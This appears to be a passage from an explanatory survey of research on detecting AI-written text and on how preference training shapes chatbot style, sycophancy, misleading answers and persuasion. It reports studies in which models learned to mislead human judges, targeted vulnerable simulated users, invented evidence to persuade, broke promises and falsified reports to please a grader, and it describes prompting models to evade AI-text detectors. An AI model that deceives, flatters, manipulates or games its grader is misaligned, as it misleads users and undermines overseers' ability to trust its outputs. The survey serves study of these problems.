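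The most important later result is that ordinary training can defeat limited judges even if nobody trains against them or knows what gives the model's text away. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, considered a program of limited size that reads the next k tokens after a prompt and looks for signs that a model wrote them. Suppose it flags the model's text more often than real text, by a margin α. Multiplying the probability of each flagged passage by e^(−α), then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, would reduce the model's average prediction error per token by at least α²/(4k). So if no slightly larger model can reduce the error by that much, no such program can flag the model's text more often than real text by that margin.

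The guaranteed improvement can be tiny. For a margin of 10 percentage points on 100-token passages, it is 0.000025 per token, measured in natural logarithms. The proof therefore rules out a detectable difference of that size only when the model has almost no error left to remove. It also covers recurrent neural networks, an older design than the one behind most chatbots, and the computing time it allows can grow exponentially with the length of the passage. The model learns to match its training text, but later training on preferences can create new differences.

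Cao and Vempala also describe a case in which the judge keeps an advantage. It is easy to multiply the proposed factors of a large number and check that they are prime, but nobody knows a fast way to factor every large number. A modest judge could therefore catch wrong answers that a much larger generator can't avoid. People who check an AI system's work have a similar advantage when an answer is easier to check than to produce, but not when they can't check it themselves.

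### Is detection impossible, or will people always adapt?

Detection is impossible only when human and AI output have exactly the same distribution. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025), subtitled "Why Perfect AI Detection Is Mathematically Impossible", bases its argument on the lowest possible error rate for a single text, (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. This rules out perfect detection whenever the distributions overlap, but it is a weak claim, since at a TV of 0.9 the best judge would be wrong only 5% of the time. A stronger claim needs evidence that TV is small for the texts in question and that the judge sees only a few of them.

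People cannot keep adapting if the generator matches human output closely enough. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) states that nothing prevents the distributions of human and generated output from becoming arbitrarily close. *DACTYL* (2025) defends continual adaptation for software, arguing that a detector needs to work only for a considerable time before its developers find its weaknesses and retrain it. Developers can collect thousands of labeled examples for each update, but most readers get hardly any.

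Between these extremes, the outcome depends on when and how fast judges and generators learn. A generator that has matched what people notice today may fail when people learn to notice something else, and developers can then train it on the new verdicts. To be safe against every future judge, it would have to match human output itself. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* leaves the best strategies in such a repeated contest to further theory. For human judges, the outcome also depends on how many labeled examples they need to learn a new sign of AI output and how many of their verdicts a developer needs to remove it.

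## How chatbots acquired a recognisable style and regular users learned it, 2022–2026

The best evidence that people can keep detecting AI output comes from chatbot prose. Training on people's preferences can give a chatbot habits that human writing lacks, and people who work with chatbots every day may see those habits often enough to learn to recognise them.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes an early example, OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by hired labelers, then applied reinforcement learning using labelers' rankings of the model's own answers. People preferred answers from a small InstructGPT model to answers from a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. Such training can make a model use a phrase more often because labelers like it, even if people seldom write it.

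### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Raters need to like a phrase only a little for this to happen. Reward models usually assume that a rater's choice between answers A and B depends on the difference between their rewards:

chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Suppose raters choose a polished answer over a plain one 52.4% of the time. The rewards for the two answers then differ by about 0.096. Under the preference-training formula given earlier, the odds of the polished answer are multiplied by exp(0.096/β). A smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point. A model that initially wrote both answers equally often will write the polished one 72% of the time after training if β is 0.1, and over 99% of the time if β is 0.02.

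*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew towards longer answers in the preference data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that models of human preference also tend to over-reward features such as bullet points and unnecessary jargon. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that length, sentiment and politeness each had only a limited influence on people's choices, but even a weak influence can shape a chatbot's style if training amplifies it. *Reward Bias Substitution* also argues that correcting one such bias redirects training towards others, so a developer who removes one habit may introduce another.

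Chatbots are best known for overusing certain words. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words whose use had jumped between 2020 and 2024 in a way that no obvious cause, such as a new disease, explained. They kept the 21 that ChatGPT-3.5 also overused when it wrote abstracts. "Delves" had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words.

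These words were much rarer in Wikipedia, news and other likely training text than in ChatGPT's abstracts. They were also not especially common in any national variety of English, which counts against a popular theory that "delve" came from Nigerian raters. Juzek and Ward compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2 model, one before and one after fine-tuning and RLHF. Human and ChatGPT abstracts were about equally predictable to the earlier version, but ChatGPT's were clearly more predictable to the later one. This pointed to the later stages of training as the source of the overuse, though the comparison covered whole abstracts rather than only the overused words.

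Juzek and Ward tested word overuse more directly in a follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025). They had the base version of Llama 3.2 and a version with further training complete 9,853 abstracts from 2020. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the further-trained version's. The further-trained version used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and 813 of those significantly more than the human authors had.

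Juzek and Ward then asked whether people like such words. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. Participants chose between two abstracts of similar length and content, one with many of the words and one with few. After they excluded careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 ratings favored the abstract with more of the words.

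That result is weaker than it first appears. The main statistical test treats all the ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs, and gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The 52.4% preference is then only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, so it could be due to chance. (The significance reported for this analysis comes from comparing 52.4% with zero instead of 50%.) An earlier experiment with 201 people in India found no clear preference for the words.

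Both experiments also suggest how a tell might disappear. In the first, people liked abstracts less when they opened with "delve". In the second, people chose the wordier abstract 54.5% of the time in most pairs, but only 46.6% when it contained "nuanced". Juzek and Ward had not planned this comparison, but they suspect that some raters had learned to notice these words. If raters dislike a word because it sounds like AI, further training on their preferences will make it rarer.

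### From single words to a whole style

The differences extend to grammar. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models about the first 500 words of human texts in six genres, from podcast transcripts to academic papers. They asked each model for 500 more words in the same style and compared the results with what the human had written next. The main analysis counted 66 features of vocabulary and grammar in 8,290 texts.

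GPT-4o used present participial clauses, as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring", at 5.3 times the human rate. It used nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", about twice as often as people did. It used "tapestry" 155 times as often as people did, and in 23% of its texts. The versions of Meta's Llama 3 trained to follow instructions had a similar noun-heavy style, while the base versions stayed much closer to human rates. A simple statistical classifier could tell the instruction-trained models' writing from people's with roughly 93% to 98% accuracy, compared with about 75% for the base models. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones.

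This comparison shows that the style comes mostly from the later training, but it doesn't show which part of that training is responsible. Instruction-trained models learn from example answers as well as from preferences, and companies publish few details of either. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted a "not X, but Y" construction in Mandarin and found that commercial models used it 2.38 to 8.68 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 for people. Twelve openly available versions of smaller models, at various stages of training, used it at most 1.41 times, and ten of them used it fewer than 0.5 times. Fine-tuning and preference training therefore don't always produce this habit. However, only two of the five model families included a preference-trained version, so heavier preference training could still explain the commercial models' higher rates. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) names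 RLHF as the probable source of the construction's overuse, but acknowledges that this is an extrapolation from research on single words.

The style is much the same from model to model, so a reader who learns one chatbot's habits learns a good deal about the others. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) found that models differed very little from one another in grammar, while journalists at *The New York Times* differed more from each other than from the models. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* reports that newer, instruction-trained models vary their grammar and vocabulary less than older models without that training. Some habits also appear in many languages. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) cites a comparison by Juzek in which GPT-4.1 overused a verb meaning something like "emphasize" in 24 of 34 languages.

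### Five readers and 300 articles

Russell and colleagues tested how well people can learn this style. They took 150 articles of under 1,000 words from eight American publications, including *The New York Times* and *National Geographic*. For each one, a model wrote an article of similar length with the same title and subtitle. Readers judged the articles without seeing the titles, in five batches of 30 human-written and 30 AI-generated articles each.

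The first two batches used GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the third, GPT-4o paraphrased its own articles sentence by sentence. The fourth used o1-pro. For the fifth, the researchers paid the five readers $45 each to list the clues they relied on and compiled the lists into a guidebook. They then prompted o1-pro to write articles that would evade a detector that used the guidebook, which they called "humanizing" the text. The table gives the percentage of AI articles caught, with false alarms on human articles in brackets.

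| | GPT-4o | Claude | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, humanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 97 (3) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (7) | 90 (23) |
| Reader 2 | 97 (0) | 80 (30) | 87 (10) | 90 (10) | 87 (10) |
| Reader 3 | 87 (7) | 100 (0) | 93 (0) | 17 (0) | 0 (3) |
| Reader 4 | 90 (7) | 97 (13) | 100 (10) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) |
| Reader 5 | 93 (0) | 93 (7) | 93 (0) | 93 (0) | 93 (0) |
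| Majority of the five | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (0) | 100 (0) |
| Pangram (software) | 100 (0) | 100 (3) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (10) |
| GPTZero (software) | 100 (0) | 97 (0) | 100 (0) | 77 (0) | 47 (3) |
| Binoculars (software) | 100 (0) | 93 (0) | 60 (7) | 73 (0) | 7 (0) |

The only detector that matched the readers' majority vote was a version of Pangram, a commercial product, trained on humanized text. Paraphrasing made Binoculars, an open-source detector, much less accurate but hardly affected the readers. They cited typical AI vocabulary in 88% of their explanations for the paraphrased articles, compared with 70% for the originals. The model that paraphrased the articles had the same habits as the one that wrote them, which would explain the increase.

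Humanizing reduced individual readers' accuracy, even though their majority vote stayed perfect. From the first batch to the last, the readers' average hit rate fell from 93% to 74% and their average false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 7%, which lowers d′ from about 3.3 to 2.1. The vote stayed perfect because the readers made different mistakes. If their errors were independent, a majority vote at the last batch's individual rates would still catch 97% of AI articles, even though Reader 3 caught none. Reader 3 had started to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both.

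The five were also chosen for their accuracy. In a pilot with five freelancers, only one did well, a person who edited AI-generated text every day. The researchers then recruited ten more people with similar experience and gave them five articles that most of the pilot group had misjudged. Five of the recruits got at least four right, and four of those joined the pilot editor after scoring at least 90% on the full first batch. The near-perfect results on that batch therefore partly reflect how the researchers chose the readers. The other four batches are a fairer test, and the group's majority vote was wrong on only one of their 240 articles. But six of the ten experienced recruits did not qualify, so regular use of chatbots doesn't guarantee the skill.

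The kind of use may also matter. One of the four weaker readers used chatbots daily, but for work in finance and operations. The four rated their certainty at 4.0 out of 5 on average, nearly as high as the five experts' 4.4.

### What the readers noticed

The experts explained each verdict in a paragraph, and GPT-4o sorted the explanations into categories the researchers had defined. Vocabulary came up in 53% of explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and the style of quotations in 22%. The experts mentioned lists of exactly three items, cheerful and vague conclusions, and quoted sources who all sounded like the article itself. They also noticed that chatbots use "notes" or "explains" where journalists keep writing "says".

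No reader noticed every sign of AI writing. About two-thirds of the GPT-4o and Claude articles included a person called Emily or Sarah, but only one expert picked up on such names. Readers could therefore improve by sharing what they know.

Much like the people who judged profiles for Jakesch and colleagues, the weaker readers relied on misleading signs. They took any fancy word as a sign of AI, whereas the experts knew which words chatbots overuse. They also expected people to write more correctly than chatbots, but in these articles the chatbots wrote more correctly.

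A list of signs may not be enough to teach the skill. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the guidebook and asked it to explain its reasoning, it caught 78% of AI articles overall, with 11% false alarms, but only 3% of the humanized ones. The experts still caught most of those, partly because new signs had appeared, such as using titles like "Dr." and "Prof." more often than journalists do.

The humanized batch is the closest this experiment came to an adaptive generator, but o1-pro received written instructions and no further training. The instructions could cover only clues the readers could describe. Training on the readers' judgments could also remove clues they used unconsciously, and continue for many rounds. Developers have since shown that further training can remove much of the style.

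### Why practice worked here

In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, feedback did not help people judge profiles, but each person saw at most twelve. A professional editor of chatbot drafts may read thousands of passages, and knows the source of each because the editor or a client requested it. Such editors have many of the labeled examples that the Vermeer experts of 1937 lacked.

The editors also had a more consistent style to learn. Fine-tuning on real profiles would have made Jakesch and colleagues' generators write more like the websites they imitated, but the instruction-trained models tested by Reinhart and colleagues produced dense, noun-heavy prose even when continuing informal speech.

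Longer texts make such a style easier to recognize. Suppose a reader knows ten words that each appear in 20% of AI articles but only 0.2% of human ones, and answers "AI" if any of them appears. If the words occur independently, the reader will catch 89% of AI articles and wrongly flag 2% of human ones. That gives a d′ of about 3.3, the level the experts reached on their first batch. A reader who knows only one of the words will miss four out of five AI articles. In practice, such words tend to occur together, so a reader would need to know more than ten to do as well, and a short profile is much less likely to contain any of them.

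Knowing a text's subject is a different skill from recognizing AI writing. In several small experiments in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, professionals could not reliably recognize AI writing in their own field, including running coaches judging training plans and spine surgeons judging application statements. Loth and colleagues, however, found that people who rated their own expertise higher were more accurate (a correlation of 0.35), but the test had so few human-written items that this may reflect only a greater readiness to answer "machine".

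### Text from the models of 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated Russell and colleagues' experiment with current models, but software can still distinguish their text from human writing. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading AI models to judge 36,427 documents from 24 public collections. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human ones. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower on 200 stories that appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models were not relying mainly on having seen the texts before.

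Each company's models also have their own style. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly identified the company behind 98% of texts generated by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A reader who has learned one company's style may therefore lose some accuracy on another's, as Reader 2 did with Claude after using only ChatGPT.

These results show only that there is still a difference for human readers to find. Desai and colleagues note that the models' explanations mention features that earlier research on AI writing had described, so some of the difference is probably visible to people. But a model's explanation may not reflect what determined its verdict.

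People have also been compiling shared lists of tells. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, studied 11,882 tags that Wikipedia editors had placed on pages they suspected of containing AI text. Editors add new signs to a shared catalog, which other editors then cite when they tag a page. By September 2026, most of the reasons editors gave cited an outside resource, such as this catalog or a noticeboard, and fewer than 20% named a feature of the text. Three editors placed about 70% of the tags. The study did not check how many of the tags were correct.

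### False accusations

Far more people are familiar with the idea of an AI style than can recognize it. Over 90% of the 74 Vermont students whom Morgenstern and colleagues surveyed felt able to recognize AI writing at least sometimes, but different students named opposite signs, such as flowery or plain language, and errors or a lack of them. Students associated AI with neutrality, whereas Wikipedia editors associated it with enthusiasm. Morgenstern and colleagues suggest that people often react to writing that doesn't suit its setting. Such a mismatch could be a useful cue because chatbots adapt poorly to different genres, but people also misjudge what a setting calls for.

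"AI-generated" can also be a general insult. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) examined 863 critical reviews of Amazon bestsellers and found that 4.4% accused the book of being written by AI. Some reviewers cited evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist, while others used the phrase to mean that the writing was shallow or formulaic.

Such suspicions can fall on innocent writers. Desai and colleagues recount that critics accused the eventual winner of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI, and that the author was later cleared of misconduct. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes an autistic professor whose emails drew a false accusation and an autistic student accused by her professor. The student thought her "formulaic" style might resemble a chatbot's.

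Writing that people edit with chatbots may also take on the style. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that even when asked for minimal edits, models increased the number of adjectives by 40% to 87% and cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. A reader who notices these changes has detected a real sign of AI, but would be wrong to conclude that a chatbot wrote the piece.

Russell and colleagues' results offer limited reassurance on this point. Their human articles were all professionally edited journalism, so the experiment doesn't show how often the experts would wrongly accuse students or autistic writers. Individually, the five experts wrongly flagged about 6% of the human articles. As a group they flagged none of the 150, but their true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 2%. At that rate, about half of their accusations would be wrong if only 2% of the texts they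 checked were AI-generated.

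## What training on human ratings does to errors and persuasion, 2024–2026

Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a lease already knows that a machine wrote the answer, but needs to know whether it is right. Training on human ratings (RLHF) can make an answer's correctness harder to judge, because raters often can't check it themselves. The model may then earn higher ratings by being correct more often or by seeming correct when it is wrong.

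### When seeming correct pays better

Suppose a model answers a share p of questions correctly. Raters approve a share a of its right answers and a share w of its wrong ones, so the share they approve overall is:

approval = p × a + (1 − p) × w

Here p is the model's accuracy, and a and w are the shares of its right and wrong answers that raters approve. Raising accuracy by 10 points adds 0.1 × (a − w) to the model's approval rate, where a − w measures how well raters tell right answers from wrong ones. Making wrong answers more convincing, so that w rises by 10 points, adds 0.1 × (1 − p).

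Suppose a model is right half the time, and experts approve 95% of its right answers and 5% of its wrong ones. Raising its accuracy by 10 percentage points would raise its overall approval rate by 9 points, while making its wrong answers persuasive enough to be approved 10 points more often would raise it by 5. Hurried raters might approve 60% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones. With them, the same gain in persuasiveness would still add 5 points, but the same gain in accuracy would add only 1.5.

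The outcome also depends on whether correctness or presentation is easier to improve. A model that lacks the information to answer correctly can improve only its presentation. But a clearer explanation can help raters recognize a right answer.

### An experiment with stories and programs

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two tasks with known answers. The first used QuALITY, a reading test with stories of about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. The second used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the tests for its problem.

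For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such questions and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated their judges, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot. The judges' verdicts correlated more strongly with this reward (0.59) than with true correctness (0.49).

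The researchers then hired people to judge the models' output from before and after training, without telling them which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the story. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

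| Task and reward | Change in outputs approved | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, reward from general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The judges approved more outputs after training, although the models were hardly more accurate. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that judges approved, rose by 24.1 percentage points with the first reward and by 18.3 points on programs. Greater readiness to approve can't fully explain this, because the judges got 58.5% of their decisions wrong on a roughly even mix of right and wrong answers. They did worse than chance, as Jakesch and colleagues' readers had with the selected profiles.

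Before training, wrong answers were often easy to spot. One argument started by defending the first option and ended up defending the second, and some of the invented quotations were irrelevant to the answer. After training, the arguments defended one option throughout, and the invented evidence supported it. The programs also became harder to read. In one case, the earlier model's program passed 58% of the problem's tests, but its structure was clear enough for a judge to see that it had missed a condition. The trained model's program passed only 33%, but its code was too tangled to follow, so the judge wrote three tests, and the program passed them all.

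Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their outputs were correct. Accuracy improved, and approval of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the problem.

### Faults in the training setup

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* describes its method as a standard RLHF process. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, after examining the code and rerunning part of the experiment. They found that the code gave the model only the first 482 tokens of each story during training. They used GPT-4o to check whether this text was enough to answer each question, and it rated the text insufficient for 86% to 88% of them. The reward models received none of the story, so they could not tell real quotations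 from invented ones.

With so little information, the model could hardly become more accurate, so it could raise its reward mainly by becoming more persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question, and wrote an argument for it.

They then fixed the setup that used general preferences. They gave the whole story to both the model and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose to about 70%, compared with roughly 50% in the original setup. Reward and accuracy rose together, so higher reward no longer came with less correct answers.

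To separate some of these changes, Chandna and colleagues ran a further test that kept the new model and instructions but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, which shows how much the missing text mattered. But unlike in the original, accuracy did not fall as reward rose, so that pattern also depended on the choice of model or the wording of its instructions.

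The repaired setup may have been more favorable than ordinary RLHF. Its instructions to the reward model describe a checker that marks which quotations appear in the story, and few human raters have such help. Chandna and colleagues also did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing the repaired model's remaining errors would be. Suppose that model is wrong on 30% of questions and judges approve 70% of its errors. They would accept a wrong answer on 21% of questions. If a model were wrong half the time and judges approved 47% of its errors, they would accept a wrong answer on about 24%. More convincing errors can therefore mislead judges less often overall if they are rare enough.

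The critique applies less to the programming result. The experiment cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task and said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

In a reply published with the critique, members of the original team said they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model. They argued that real raters with little time can't check a long article either, and that earlier research on supervising AI had also given judges limited information. They added that popular training software often cuts long texts short, and that companies with less computing power than the leading developers may do the same. They said they had not told the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so, and they stood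 by their description of the result as unintended.

The reply's defense of the limited reward model is reasonable, since a hurried rater can't check everything. Its defense of cutting the story for the model in training is weaker, because a developer would normally let the model read the text it has to answer questions about. Chandna and colleagues also object that the paper never mentioned these limits. An appendix table lists the reward models' inputs, and the story isn't among them, but a reader could easily miss what that implies.

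The experiment still shows that a model can learn to mislead people without being instructed to. The human judges could consult the story, unlike the reward model, yet the model's errors fooled them more often after training. The experiment doesn't show that RLHF usually has this effect, and the increases of 24 and 18 points are not estimates of the effect in commercial chatbots, which depends on how well the ratings used to train them track correctness.

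### How reliable raters are

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly raters hold their preferences. Fifty people chose the better answer from each of several pairs of chatbot answers and explained some of their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected answer labeled as their choice. In 91% of these 200 cases, their explanation did not mention the swap. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*, and earlier researchers found a similar rate, 87%, when they swapped photographs of faces.

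One participant chose an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the answer they had rejected, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. A rater's written reasons are therefore poor evidence that they compared the answers carefully.

The experiment doesn't show that the first choices were wrong. Participants saw only one answer on the explanation page, so they had to remember the other, and some may have noticed the swap without saying so. About 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, either during the experiment or in a questionnaire afterwards. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, which is a more direct sign of weak ratings. The dataset's creators had reported 63% agreement between themselves and their raters.

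Unreliable ratings don't by themselves favor persuasion over correctness. If raters reversed 20% of their verdicts at random, the difference in approval between right and wrong answers would shrink by 40%, and so would the reward for sounding convincing. With enough ratings, a reward model could still learn which answers people prefer on average.

Noise in the labels may make a reward model rely more on superficial features. Wu reversed some of the labels in a large preference dataset and trained reward models on the result. With 30% of labels reversed, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 to 0.29 in the smaller of two reward models. The damage was also hard to notice. Reversing 10% of labels lowered that model's accuracy on a standard test by only 0.9 points. With half reversed, the labels carried no information, and picking the highest-scoring of 64 answers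 was no better than picking one at random. Yet the top score kept rising as the number of answers grew, so a developer watching only the scores would have thought the answers were improving.

### Agreeing with the user

Errors that raters share are a bigger problem than random ones, because collecting more ratings does not average them out. One such error is preferring answers that agree with the user. *Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to affirm a user's beliefs even when they are false.

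Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training will increase it. Divide the possible answers to a mistaken user into those that agree and those that correct the mistake. In the notation used earlier for preference training, where r is an answer's reward and a smaller β allows the model to change more, the result is:

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (average of exp(r / β) among agreeing answers) / (average of exp(r / β) among correcting answers)

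The averages here are of exp(r/β), which gives great weight to the highest rewards. Suppose every correction earns a reward of 1, while nine out of ten agreeing answers earn 0 and the tenth is charming enough to earn 4. Agreeing answers then have a mean reward of only 0.4. If the model starts out agreeing 20% of the time, light training with β = 4 lowers that to about 19%. Stronger training with β = 1 raises it to 37%, because the model has learned to produce the rare charming answer. A developer who checked only the average rewards, or tested only light training, would expect stronger training to reduce agreement.

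The formula also implies that sycophancy is unlikely to increase much if a model almost never agrees with a particular false belief. Training then has few agreeing answers to favor, so only a very large reward difference would change the model's behavior much.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement, using factual questions on which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The answers that agreed earned a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several answers to these questions, sycophancy increased with the number of answers. The same procedure reduced sycophancy on the remaining questions. Optimizing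 for human preferences can therefore make a chatbot more sycophantic on some questions even as it becomes more truthful on most.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because an independent rater may not share that person's misconception. They did not test this. By then, OpenAI had added user ratings to ChatGPT's training, and those users were rating answers to their own questions.

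### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

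OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that this weakened the influence of its main reward signal. OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This is the company's own diagnosis, and it doesn't separate the effect of the new ratings from that of the update's other changes.

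*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers found the model slightly "off" before its release, but that OpenAI went ahead because of favorable A/B tests, which compare how separate groups of users react to different versions. The testers had instructions to focus on tone and style but none to look for sycophancy.

The quick reversal shows that people can notice a change in a chatbot's behavior even when its ratings look good. The ratings probably missed the change partly because each thumbs-up applies to a single reply. Praise for one business plan may seem deserved, and the flattery becomes obvious only when the chatbot praises every plan. People who see many replies are therefore more likely to notice it. This flattery was also easier to notice because it was crude and affected everyone at once.

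A model could learn to flatter more selectively. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate and deceive when this earned better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the chatbots learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations with such a chatbot would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, not how often real chatbots manipulate people.

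### Training a model to persuade

In persuasion research, the goal of training is unambiguous because developers can explicitly reward a model for changing someone's beliefs. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, in which 19 language models argued about 707 political issues. Further training increased the models' persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and changes to their instructions by as much as 27%. Using larger models or tailoring messages to the individual had smaller effects.

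Hackenburg and colleagues then checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. The methods that made a model more persuasive systematically made its claims less accurate. The researchers attribute the gains in persuasion to the models' ability to retrieve and use information quickly. The false claims may not be what persuaded people. A model that produces more facts per reply may get more of them wrong, and the quantity may be what persuades. In either case, people who changed their minds had no reliable protection against the errors.

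Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, observed how tactics change during such training. They used records of criminal trials held from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One language model played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence. Another played a juror and reported its probability of convicting after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward was essentially the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

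For the smaller of the two main prosecutor models, training increased the average rise in the juror's belief from 49 to 86 percentage points when that belief started at 10%. The number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also invented more when they tried to sell a house or give nutrition advice, tasks they had not trained on. Logical argument, misrepresenting the evidence and pressing the juror to change its mind were all associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, and the reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest methods.

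These inventions became easier to spot as training went on, unlike the errors in Wen and colleagues' experiment. When Wei and colleagues gave the same checking model claims invented early and late in training, it accepted fewer of the late ones. This may be because the juror accepted crude inventions, so the reward didn't favor subtler ones. People with the evidence list might also have caught these inventions, but the experiment had no human participants. The prosecutor models also became worse at recognizing their own inventions, so some may have been mistakes rather than lies.

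Several remedies helped only partly. Telling the prosecutor which tactics were unacceptable reduced their use at first, but the effect faded during training. The prosecutor learned to recognize invented claims almost perfectly, yet kept inventing them. Penalizing unacceptable tactics reduced them by more than half, but persuasiveness improved by only about a quarter. The best compromise combined explicit guidance, examples of honest persuasion from a stronger model, and penalties. The same AI model set the penalties and later counted the tactics, and training against an automated monitor can teach a model to avoid detection as well as to behave better.

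### Learning what the grader wants

In all of these experiments, training could work by reinforcing habits that happened to please a particular judge. Those habits might fail with a judge who looks for something else. But a model that has learned to infer what its judge rewards could adjust to a new judge without further training.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The grader was an automated process, so this is evidence about seeking high scores from software, not from human raters.

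A model that optimizes for its grader's approval and one that follows its developers' intent behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who insist on honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. None of the documents described how an AI model responds, so the copies could not just imitate an example.

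Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early version when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the late version followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or company leaders more than the early version did. The increase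 was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

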